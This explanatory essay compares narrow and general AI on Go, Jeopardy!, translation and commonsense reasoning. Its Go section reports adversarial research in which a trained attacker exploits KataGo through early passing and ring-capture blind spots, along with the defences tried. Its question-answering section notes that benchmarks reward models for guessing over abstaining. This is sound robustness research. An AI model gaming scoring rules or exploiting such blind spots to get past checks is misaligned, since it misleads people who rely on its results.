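After his defeat, Lee described Go programs as an "entity that cannot be defeated". *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), by the research group FAR AI, quotes the remark and explains how the group's researchers and their colleagues found a way to defeat KataGo. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did.

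In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely.

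The team repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary used a very different attack. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, far more than it needs to outplay any professional. At 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72%.

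The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. But people can learn its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied its games and then played a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games, according to the team's published record, *Human games*. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a top professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone.

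KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but further training restored its success with a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small overlapping patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers against each:

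| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Positions the defender searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds, against the final round's attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The 91% came from a new attack that got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. All the other attacks in the table used rings. The defences made attacks harder. For example, the attacker that won 81% against the nine-round version won only 4% once the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. But KataGo was learning to handle particular rings, whereas a beginner can defend against all of them once the ring attack has been explained.

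The vision transformer's failure suggests that the type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that trains only against itself has an opponent with the same blind spots, so it may never encounter moves that exploit them.

### What "superhuman" means for a Go program

These results are a problem for Elo ratings as well as for KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo would beat Wang, and Wang beats the adversary. No rating scale can place each of them above the player it beats. A single rating per player works only when opponents play roughly the same kind of game.

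KataGo is still superhuman against ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a match, but he began each game with a two-stone advantage (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). The program had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Even so, few people in the Go world had expected him to win.

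The best player in the world needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo, while an amateur who knew its weakness could give a KataGo bot nine stones and still win. A Go program can be superhuman, in that it gets better results than people do against opponents who aren't looking for its mistakes, and still judge some positions worse than a person would. In the ring positions, its judgement is worse than a beginner's. Narrowness alone can't explain this, since Tseng and colleagues point out that language models also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them. But narrowness does limit how the weakness can be fixed, because nobody can explain the trick to KataGo in words.

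## Jeopardy! and open question answering

A chess or Go program receives an exact position and a complete set of rules, while a contestant on *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz, gets an English clue that may be on any subject and may contain a pun, and has a few seconds to interpret it. In 2011 IBM's Watson, which was built for the quiz, beat the show's two most famous champions. About a decade later, language models not built for quizzes could answer the same kind of clue. Both a purpose-built system and general models have done this task, so we can compare them directly.

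IBM was looking for a successor to Deep Blue that would also be useful to its business customers. David Ferrucci, who led the project, recalls that executives had pitched the idea within the company for several years and that most people didn't think it was possible. After Watson won on *Jeopardy!*, AI experts called the victory even more extraordinary than Deep Blue's, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*.

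### What the quiz demanded

The first of three contestants to press a buzzer gets to answer. A right answer adds the clue's value to the player's score and a wrong one subtracts it. A player who has probability p of being right about a clue worth v dollars can therefore expect to gain

pv − (1 − p)v = (2p − 1)v,

which is negative if p is below one half. So a contestant needs to know a lot, but also needs to judge quickly how likely an answer is to be right.

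Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) measured both abilities in *Building Watson*. Precision is the share of attempted clues that a system gets right, and a system can raise it by attempting only the clues it is most confident about. Suppose two systems would each get 40% right if they answered every clue. If the first system's confidence scores perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, it will get 80% right on the half it is most confident about, while a second system whose scores are unrelated to correctness will stay at 40% however few clues it attempts.

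IBM's team calculated that to compete with champions, a machine would have to answer about 70% of clues, get more than 80% of those right, and take no more than three seconds on each. Winners of past games had typically beaten their opponents to the buzzer on 40% to 50% of clues and answered 85% to 95% of those correctly. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, averaged 62% of clues and got 92% of those right. IBM already had one of the better question-answering programs in the world, which four people had developed over six years. It got 13% of *Jeopardy!* clues right, and 47% of the 5% it was most confident about.

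IBM and the show's producers agreed to exclude clues that used pictures, sound or video, and clues that needed spoken instructions from the host, such as one that required contestants to split "Vain" into the postal abbreviations of Virginia and Indiana. This restricted the quiz slightly, but Watson still had to handle rhymes and other wordplay that needed no such instructions.

The remaining clues varied widely. In a random sample of 20,000, Ferrucci and colleagues found 2,500 different words for the type of answer wanted, such as "maneuver" in a clue about castling. The 200 most common types covered less than half of the sample, so building a database for each of them would still have left most clues uncovered. Watson could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2% of clues and had to find the other answers in ordinary text.

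### How Watson answered a clue

Watson first analysed the wording of a clue. Its programs parsed the grammar, picked out names, dates and relations, and identified the "focus", the part of the clue that the answer would replace. In the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", the focus is "he", which indicates little except that the answer is a man.

Watson then searched its stored encyclopedias, newswire articles, literary works and other texts, since it had no internet connection during play. It took titles and names from the results as candidate answers, usually several hundred. The engineers aimed to have the right answer among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues, because no later step could supply an answer the search had missed. Quick tests then cut the list to about 100.

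For each remaining candidate answer, Watson searched again with that answer added to the words of the clue. Adding "Nixon" turned up the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring programs then assessed such evidence. One counted the words shared by the clue and the passage, giving rare words more weight. Another looked for long matching stretches, such as the date. "Ford" does almost as well as "Nixon" on both tests, because both names are in the passage. A third program compared the logical structure of the clue and the passage. The correct answer is the person who was pardoned, and in the passage that is Nixon.

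Other scorers checked places and dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. The date scorer ruled out Thoreau because he lived in the nineteenth century.

Finally, Watson merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined each candidate's scores into one estimate of the probability that it was right. The team used machine learning on old clues with known answers to set the weight of each score, and trained separate models for different kinds of clue. Watson pressed the buzzer if its best candidate passed a threshold. Adam Nedeff, a researcher for the National Archives of Game Show History, explains that the threshold depended on the players' scores and on the number and value of the clues left.

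On a single processor, all this took two hours per clue. The team cut this to about three seconds by spreading the work over thousands of processor cores. Over three years, the core group of about 20 researchers had run more than 5,500 experiments and found that no one algorithm dominated. Watson was therefore not built on a single idea about how to answer questions, and Ferrucci had assumed from the start that there wasn't one. He didn't expect to learn how people answer questions either. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* quotes him as saying that "the goal is not to model the human brain."

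### The 2011 match

The match aired over three days in February 2011. Watson won $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, the other champion. These totals exaggerate Watson's lead in knowledge, because Watson could press the buzzer faster and more consistently than a person. A match is also a small sample, as Ferrucci and colleagues had warned beforehand. Their tests on more than 2,000 clues that Watson had not trained on are better evidence. By 2010, when Watson attempted 70% of the clues, about 85% of its answers were correct, which put it in the range of past winners.

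Watson's best-known mistake came in Final Jeopardy, the last clue of a game, which every player must answer. The category was US cities, and the clue asked for one whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a battle. The right answer was Chicago, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????", with the question marks showing its low confidence. According to The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?*, the engineers had stopped Watson from using the category to rule out answers, because so many categories are puns that it did better without them. They had overlooked that Final Jeopardy categories are never jokes, which most contestants would have noticed on their own.

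### How narrow Watson was

The team wanted technology it could reuse. Ferrucci and colleagues distinguish Watson from DeepQA, the software framework for generating candidate answers, scoring evidence and combining the scores. Very little of that framework is specific to a quiz. But Watson also had components for rhyming clues and for clues whose two answers overlap, as in "A Hard Day's Night of the Living Dead". It had statistical models of the other players and a betting strategy partly learned by reinforcement. Its confidence estimates came from past *Jeopardy!* clues, and the team found that Watson did worse on test clues written after 2002, when the show had made its clues more playful.

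The team tested how far the technology would transfer by giving it questions from TREC, a US government-sponsored evaluation. TREC questions have a much simpler form than *Jeopardy!* clues, so they should have been easier to interpret for a system good at answering questions in general. To adapt DeepQA, the engineers added parts of two older programs designed for TREC and retrained the final ranking on TREC questions. Adding the parts took a few weeks in 2008.

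| | TREC before adaptation | TREC after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepQA, 2008 | about 35% | over 60% |
| DeepQA, 2010 | 51% | 67% |

DeepQA answered more than 50% of *Jeopardy!* clues correctly in 2008, so its accuracy fell considerably when the team applied it to TREC's simpler questions without adapting it. Still, its unadapted score on TREC rose by 16 points in two years while the team was mainly working on the quiz, which suggests that many improvements were general. The adapted system also beat both older programs on TREC, the task they had been designed for. They had scored below 50% on TREC and below 15% on *Jeopardy!*. Watson was a narrow system that engineers built using DeepQA, a general method for a certain family of problems.

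Watson handled questions whose answers some document states more or less outright. Medicine, which IBM chose as the next application, has many questions of another kind. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a 32-year-old woman with diabetes and failing kidneys, whose hemoglobin is low but whose blood cells look normal. To explain this, a doctor has to see that she has anemia, recall that one cause of this type is a lack of the hormone erythropoietin, and know that the kidneys make it. No document describes this patient, though a textbook may state each step.

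The IBM team tested a version of Watson adapted to medicine on 500 multiple-choice questions from study guides for medical exams. They also built WatsonPaths, which broke each case into simple questions, sent them to Watson, and linked the answers in a graph to find the best-supported conclusion.

| | All 500 questions | 156 diagnosis questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text search | 30.6% | 41.0% |
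| Watson, adapted to medicine | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% |

Guessing would have scored about 20% on the full set, so some of Watson's ability carried over. Watson did well when one phrase in the question pointed strongly to a diagnosis. It did worse when another fact ruled that diagnosis out or when the question included irrelevant details. WatsonPaths helped because its designers supplied the missing reasoning as a new layer of software.

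Watson for Oncology, a product that recommended cancer treatments, is more famous but is weaker evidence about transfer. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reported that the recommendations came from training by human overseers. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, likewise describes a knowledge base that experts curated, mainly from published guidelines and the experience of one New York cancer center. So the product did not learn oncology by reading, although its marketing emphasised its ability to process huge amounts of data.

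The review covers 26 studies of how often the product agreed with teams of doctors. Agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.83% and was generally lower for older patients, for advanced disease and in places where the recommended treatments were hard to get. Agreement is a weak measure, because either side may be wrong and a hospital may have good local reasons to differ. But a system whose advice suits one place and not another has not learned to treat patients in general. BigDATAwire (2021) describes a cancer clinic that spent a reported $62 million developing a system with IBM but did not get the major impact it had hoped for. Mark Kris, who led the deployment at Memorial Sloan Kettering, said that the part of a study that leads a doctor to change a treatment may not be the study's main point. Watson was good at finding what a text states, but doctors often need something else from it.

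### Question answering with pretrained models

Watson looked up its answers while it played. In 2020 the Google researchers Adam Roberts, Colin Raffel and Noam Shazeer tested how well a model could answer questions without looking anything up. They fine-tuned T5, a language model pretrained on web text, on pairs of questions and answers. During testing they gave it only the question, so any facts it used had to come from its weights. That same year, Tom Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 in a few-shot setting, without fine-tuning, by putting up to 64 example questions in the model's input.

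Patrick Lewis and colleagues, also in 2020, combined a language model with a search component, in a design known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Given a question x, the search component finds passages z in Wikipedia, and the language model reads them and writes an answer y. The probability of an answer is

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z),

where the sum runs over the passages found. The first factor measures how relevant a passage appears to be, and the second how likely the answer is given that passage. An answer does well if several relevant passages support it. Watson used much the same principle, but needed dozens of separate programs to judge what a passage supports. RAG does this with one trained network.

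Brown's group compared all three approaches on TriviaQA, a set of questions written by trivia enthusiasts, and Natural Questions, a set of queries people typed into Google.

| System (2020) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned, no documents | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| RAG, fine-tuned, with Wikipedia | 68.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-3, no examples | 64.3% | 14.6% |
| GPT-3, one example | 68.0% | 23.0% |
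| GPT-3, up to 64 examples | 71.2% | 29.9% |

GPT-3 beat the fine-tuned systems at trivia without being trained for it. It did much worse than they did on questions taken from Google searches, so looking facts up in documents was still useful even though a model could store facts in its weights. Documents are also easier to update than weights.

General models became good at *Jeopardy!* too soon afterwards. In 2023, O'Leary's *An analysis of Watson vs. BARD vs. ChatGPT* tested the two chatbots on the clues from Watson's match. Both were about as accurate as Watson on the clues where Watson had been highly confident.

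Noever and McKee (2026), in *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, tested a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on all 529,939 clues in an open collection covering 41 seasons. The 9-gigabyte model runs on a single graphics processor and typically answered in under a second. It got 67.0% right, though the true figure is probably a few points higher because the scoring rejected some correct answers that were worded differently. They cite O'Leary's figure of 75.4% for Watson over all the clues in its match. They also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a far larger model from Anthropic, on two samples of 300 clues, and it got 96% of one and 95% of the other right.

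These models may have seen many of the clues during pretraining, since fans have copied them all over the web. To check, Noever and McKee looked separately at 8,950 clues that aired after Qwen's training data ended. Qwen got 65% of them, only two points less than on the whole collection, so it cannot have been relying mainly on remembered clues. The check is less informative for Opus 4.8, which is newer and may have trained on some of these clues.

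Noever and McKee exaggerate when they say that Watson "by construction scores zero" on clues written after it was built. They did not test this, and IBM's team routinely measured Watson on clues it had not trained on. New clues are usually about old facts. Watson would have failed on clues about events more recent than its texts, but so does a language model without a search tool.

Much of the work on Watson went into interpreting the clues. A language model gets this ability from pretraining and instruction fine-tuning, and uses it for every other task posed in words. Qwen answered 71% of the easy clues and 64% of the hard ones correctly, a small drop given that the show's writers make the higher-value clues harder for people. It did much worse on wordplay (58%) than on science (88%), probably in part because language models process text as tokens rather than individual letters.

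General models also took far less work to adapt to new fields. Watson's engineers needed weeks to adapt it to another set of factual questions, and years later its medical version got fewer than half of the exam questions right. In 2023 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft found that GPT-4, with no special medical training or prompting, scored more than 20 points above the passing score on practice materials for the US medical licensing exam.

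Watson, a narrow system, won at *Jeopardy!* when no general model came close, so the quiz did not require one. But its win doesn't settle whether question answering as a whole needs general intelligence. Watson's designers had to add more components for questions that required several steps of reasoning about a new case, and the systems that have since done well on such questions are general models.

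### Knowing when not to answer

For many years, Watson was better than its successors at detecting when its answer was likely to be wrong. It would have got about a quarter of the match's clues wrong if it had answered them all, but it was right on 94.1% of the clues for which its confidence was high. The chatbots that O'Leary tested could give conflicting answers when he repeated a clue, a sign that they were sometimes guessing.

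*GRACE* (2025) compared language models with human quiz players on questions whose clues appear one at a time. Even the strongest models were less confident than people when they were right and more confident when they were wrong. GPT-4 was the most likely to buzz with a wrong answer. People who knew the answer became more ready to buzz as more clues appeared, while the models became less ready.

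Generality doesn't seem to make this weakness inevitable. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model's confidence on a set of multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that the later training that turned it into an assistant weakened this match. The penalty used in pretraining encourages accurate probabilities, but later training and testing often reward something else. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) pointed out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

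They illustrated this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for language models. The last column gives each model's score under the quiz's rule, which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score per 100 questions under the quiz's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
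| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini would rank above the newer model on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. The newer model was far better at abstaining, but it still got fewer than half of the questions it attempted right. Watson's developers had aimed for 80%, though on easier questions.

Watson had two advantages in estimating how likely it was to be right. Its engineers trained these estimates on thousands of clues with known answers, and the game penalized mistakes, which gave them a reason to make the estimates accurate. Developers can give a general model similar help. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (2026) describes a quiz competition entry that produces an answer in one step and decides whether to buzz in another. A wrong buzz loses half as much as a right one gains, so if P is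 the probability of being right, the expected gain is P − 0.5(1 − P), which is positive whenever P is above one third. The designers let the system buzz only when the model's stated confidence was at least 90%. The benefit of waiting for more clues may justify some of that gap, but the designers also wanted a margin of safety in case the model was overconfident.

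## Machine translation

The argument that machine translation requires knowledge of the world is older than the term "AI-complete". Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician and one of the first people to work full time on machine translation, made it in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), where he called such translation "just a dream which will not come true in the foreseeable future". He used "high quality" to mean the standard of a qualified human translator and "fully automatic" to mean that nobody would have to correct the output.

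### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel's example was a short passage about a boy called John, who looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and most languages have different words for the two, so a translator has to choose. Readers understand it as a playpen without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would pick the right meaning.

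Grammar doesn't help distinguish a writing pen from a playpen, because both senses of "pen" are nouns. A program could look for related words nearby, but Bar-Hillel showed how this fails. If it links "pen" with "inkstand", it will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested that a machine could settle the meaning of any word from enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. The passage doesn't contain that fact, so a machine can't learn it by reading more of the passage.

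His colleagues usually asked why they couldn't give the machine this knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". It would also need to reason, because people know far more than they have memorized. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end.

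He admitted that such sentences might be rare, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But if they turn up at all, a person has to check the translation. He also warned that early progress would be misleading, because the last 20% of the work would take many times as much effort as the first 80%.

The argument depends on two claims. The first is that professional translation takes general knowledge and the ability to reason with it, and the second is that no machine will have these. A program that could only translate, but did so as well as a professional, would refute the first claim, whereas a general model that translated that well would refute only the second.

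### From rules to neural networks

Early programs used dictionaries and hand-written rules. In 1954 researchers at Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated about 60 Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. A programmer could always add a rule to interpret "pen" as a playpen in "The box was in the pen," but Bar-Hillel thought the next example would show that such fixes were futile.

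Around 1990, researchers at IBM began to replace the rules with statistics from texts that existed in two languages, such as the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. To translate an English sentence e into French, a system of this kind looks for the French sentence f that maximizes

p(f) · p(e|f).

The first factor is how likely f is as a piece of French, which the system estimates from short runs of words in French text. The second is how well f matches the English, which it estimates from translated sentence pairs. Later versions matched whole phrases instead of single words, and Google Translate used this method until 2016.

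Bar-Hillel's argument was an appendix to a survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), which also criticized the "overestimation of statistics". His example shows why he might have worried about relying on statistics. The French word for a playpen, "parc", also means "park", so a phrase-based system might translate his sentence correctly just because "dans le parc" is a very common phrase and "dans le stylo" is not. The same preference would then make it more likely to translate "the ink was in the pen" as if the ink were in a playpen.

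In 2016 Google switched to a neural network that read the whole source sentence before it produced a translation. Human judges who compared the two systems on simple, isolated sentences found about 60% fewer errors in the new one's output. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced the Transformer, a network that makes better use of context. For each word i, it gives every word j a weight

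a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d),

and then represents word i by the weighted sum Σ_j a_ij v_j. Here q, k and v are lists of numbers that the network computes from each word, and d is the length of q and k. When it processes "pen", it can give a large weight to "box", so that the result reflects a pen with a box in it. Whether this leads to the right French word depends on what the network has learned about boxes and pens.

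These neural systems were still narrow. Vaswani's group trained their English–German model on about 4.5 million sentence pairs, and it could only translate English into German. But nearly all large language models now use the Transformer, so the design of general models came from work on a narrow task. When Brown's group tested GPT-3 in 2020, it could translate fairly well into English when given a few examples, though nobody had trained it specifically to translate and about 93% of its training text was English. It was noticeably worse at translating out of English.

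### The claim of human parity

In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that a narrow neural system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They meant that people scored its translations and those of professionals about equally, with no statistically significant difference. The judges were bilingual crowd workers who looked at one sentence at a time.

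Two groups re-examined the claim that year. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare the machine's version with a human one. The translators showed no significant preference for the human version when they judged the accuracy of single sentences, but they clearly preferred it when they saw whole articles. A system that translates each sentence separately can, for example, give the same organization two different names, which readers can't notice from one sentence. It would also translate Bar-Hillel's sentence without the earlier information that the box was a toy box.

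Antonio Toral and colleagues pointed out that half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English to make the test, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better, so Microsoft's claim was too strong. Still, a system that could only translate had come close enough to professionals that crowd workers reading single sentences could not tell which translations were better.

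### General models take the lead

Every year the organizers of WMT, a conference on machine translation, set a new test and recruit people to judge the results. Their 2023 report was subtitled to describe large language models as "here but not quite there yet", and GPT-4 shared the top places with online translation services. In 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners in nine of 11 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet".

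The 2025 contest avoided the main faults of the 2018 comparison. As Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, all the texts were originally written in the language the systems translated from, and the systems received whole documents. Where they had enough material, the organizers kept the documents that a program predicted would be hardest to translate. They collected translations from 60 systems and had people judge about 18 systems for each of 16 language pairs. For 14 pairs, the judges marked every error as minor or major and then gave each passage a score from 0 to 100. For the other two, a formula calculated the score from the errors the judges marked.

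The judges ranged from experienced translators to linguistics students and paid crowd workers, though the organizers call them professional annotators. English to Japanese had 40 judges and English to Czech had one.

The organizers simply prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google, to translate. It was the best machine translator, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 language pairs, and it matched or beat the professional human translation in 10 of the 15 pairs that had one. The table gives the average scores for seven pairs. ONLINE-B is an online translation service whose name the organizers withheld. Judges and systems differed between pairs, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

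| English into | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Shy-hunyuan-MT | ONLINE-B | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 83.4 | 76.2 | 80.2 | – | 70.5 |
| Chinese | 83.8 | 84.0 | 88.2 | – | 82.1 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 83.7 | 79.9 | 78.0 | 89.2 |
| Serbian | 94.2 | 92.5 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 88.7 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 68.0 | 63.2 | 51.8 | 87.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 82.8 | 1.7 | 67.2 | 92.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 77.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 78.5 |

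Beating the human translation means less than it may seem. The translations came from professional agencies but did not necessarily get the careful revision that a published book or sworn document would. One of Gemini's ten successes was Maasai, where it scored only 9.8 out of 100, against 9.6 for the human translation. Even so, *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) also found machine systems more accurate than the human reference, though the ranking of systems changed with the scoring method.

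Shy-hunyuan-MT is hard to classify as narrow or general because it is a language model, with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned for translation. It ranked first on automatic metrics in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Human judges usually placed it below Gemini, although it was the best of the small open models in 10 pairs. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the rankings differ because its developers used similar metrics as the reward in training. Scores for Egyptian Arabic were very low for a different reason, which is that many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect.

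The organizers anonymize online services, so the results do not show where Google Translate or DeepL finished. Of the three services in the contest, only ONLINE-B scored well enough on the automatic metrics to reach the human judges, in six language pairs. Its best result was in Serbian, where it came third or fourth, ahead of the human translation. However, ONLINE-B did notably worse when a translation researcher re-marked 40 of the Serbian documents. The Russian company Yandex entered a fine-tuned version of its language model under its own name and tied for eighth to tenth place in English to Russian, with a score of 72.0.

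### WMT26

WMT (2026) changed the task for the 2026 contest, announcing that each text would come with instructions, such as to use a formal tone, follow a glossary or leave a web page's code intact, and that ignoring them would count as an error. This suits general models, which developers train to follow many kinds of instructions.

The University of Amsterdam's entries show how the field has moved. In 2025 its team fine-tuned a small language model for translation, but in 2026 it used existing models without further training. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*. They prompted GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to translate each text eight times, improving on the previous draft each time. Gemini then compared the drafts in pairs, and the team submitted the one that won most often. They used a language model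 as the judge because the standard metrics had ranked the previous year's translations little better than chance.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) ranks the 2026 systems automatically and places GPT-5.5, Wayfinder and Lumen near the top. It describes all three as general-purpose, but the conference programme, Machine Translate's *WMT26*, lists Wayfinder as an ensemble built for the contest and Lumen as a system specially trained for translation.

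Human translators who corrected a machine's draft came first in this ranking, with an average rank of 1.3, while those who worked from scratch averaged 13.3. Bar-Hillel had recommended having people correct machine drafts in 1960. A program did the ranking, so human judges would be needed to establish whether the corrected drafts were better.

### Sentences that depend on knowledge of the world

The sentence about the pen is now a poor test because it is famous and is probably in models' training data, along with the explanation. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 new examples that are hard for machines, many of them similar to it. For each example, the contributor had to supply a correct translation and write rules that any good translation must satisfy. The organizers accepted an example only if at least eight of ten systems broke a rule.

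One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse, "sestra", is feminine, but people who hold a men's record are men. As with the pen, the translator has to apply a fact that isn't in the sentence. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine word.

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 43.7% of the 911 examples that the team chose for testing, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 34.5% and Google Translate passed 2.9%, with the model Gemma 4 checking the rules. These figures do not measure how well the systems translate ordinary text, because contributors were looking for failures. But contributors tried to defeat all three, among other systems, so the gap between them is informative.

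The team also gave the rules to a group of language models before they translated, which raised the models' average pass rate from 7.3% to 89.8%. Part of the increase came from rules that reveal the answer. When the models had to write their own rules first, they reached only 13.0%. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that models can usually produce the right translation but fail to recognize what makes a sentence difficult. The remaining problem seems to be that models often fail to use knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought a machine could not have.

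### How far translation fell to general models

Special training for translation still helps. At WMT25, Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned for translation, won English to Chinese with a score of 88.4, ahead of Gemini's 83.8. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Cohere fine-tuned its general model Command A+ for translation. The model's score on the WMT26 test rose from 76.5 to 83.6, above DeepL (81.4), Google Translate (68.2) and open general models more than three times its size. In European languages, DeepL beat every general model in the comparison. But Cohere left out the strongest closed models, and GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than people, scored the translations.

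A system that only translates can beat a small general model. NLLB, a translation network with 3.3 billion parameters, scored 75.6 in Bhojpuri at WMT25, against 56.0 for Gemma 3, which has 27 billion. In Icelandic it beat two smaller general models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, although both beat it in Serbian. A company that needs a cheap translator for a less common language may still do better with a narrow system.

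People still need to correct machine translations. When Cohere had people check a strong system's translations of the WMT26 test into nine major languages, the checkers found at least one major error in 24% of the passages. The WMT25 organizers reported that the best systems still had trouble with specialist terminology in some languages.

Whether narrow systems or general models mastered translation first depends on the standard. Narrow systems were the first to produce translations good enough for everyday use, and by 2018 they were close to professional quality on single sentences of news. Broadly trained models were the first to match professionals on whole documents in many languages. Most of their specialist competitors now start from the same kind of model. All but one of the outside teams at WMT25 used a generative language model, even if they needed it only for translation.

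The lack of a narrow solution is better evidence for the general-models reading here than it usually is, because researchers spent more than sixty years on systems that only translate, with large companies paying for much of the recent work. General models overtook those systems within a few years. This isn't proof, since most researchers stopped building purely narrow systems while those systems were still improving. The results for Shy-hunyuan-MT also suggest that a good translator may need broad training but not all the abilities of a general model. With only 7 billion weights, Shy-hunyuan-MT came within four points of Gemini in Russian, Czech, Italian and Serbian.

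## Commonsense reasoning and the Winograd schemas

Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen depends on a fact that nearly every adult knows but almost nobody writes down. AI researchers call such facts common sense, and in 1959 John McCarthy described the Advice Taker, a program for reasoning with them.

Common sense seemed to require general intelligence because each piece of it is useful for many things. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, give the example that if an object doesn't fit in a container, a larger object won't fit either. People use this fact to pack a suitcase, to follow a story about someone packing one, and to think about fitting an article into a word limit. A machine that understood it should be able to do all three. Also, nobody can list in advance which everyday facts a conversation will require.

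### Writing common sense down

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to build roughly the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had called chimerical. He named the project Cyc, from "encyclopedia". His earlier program, Eurisko, made discoveries using rules of thumb, and he was frustrated by how much knowledge he had to encode for each new field. With Cyc, people would write down the basic concepts and rules of everyday life once, for use in every field.

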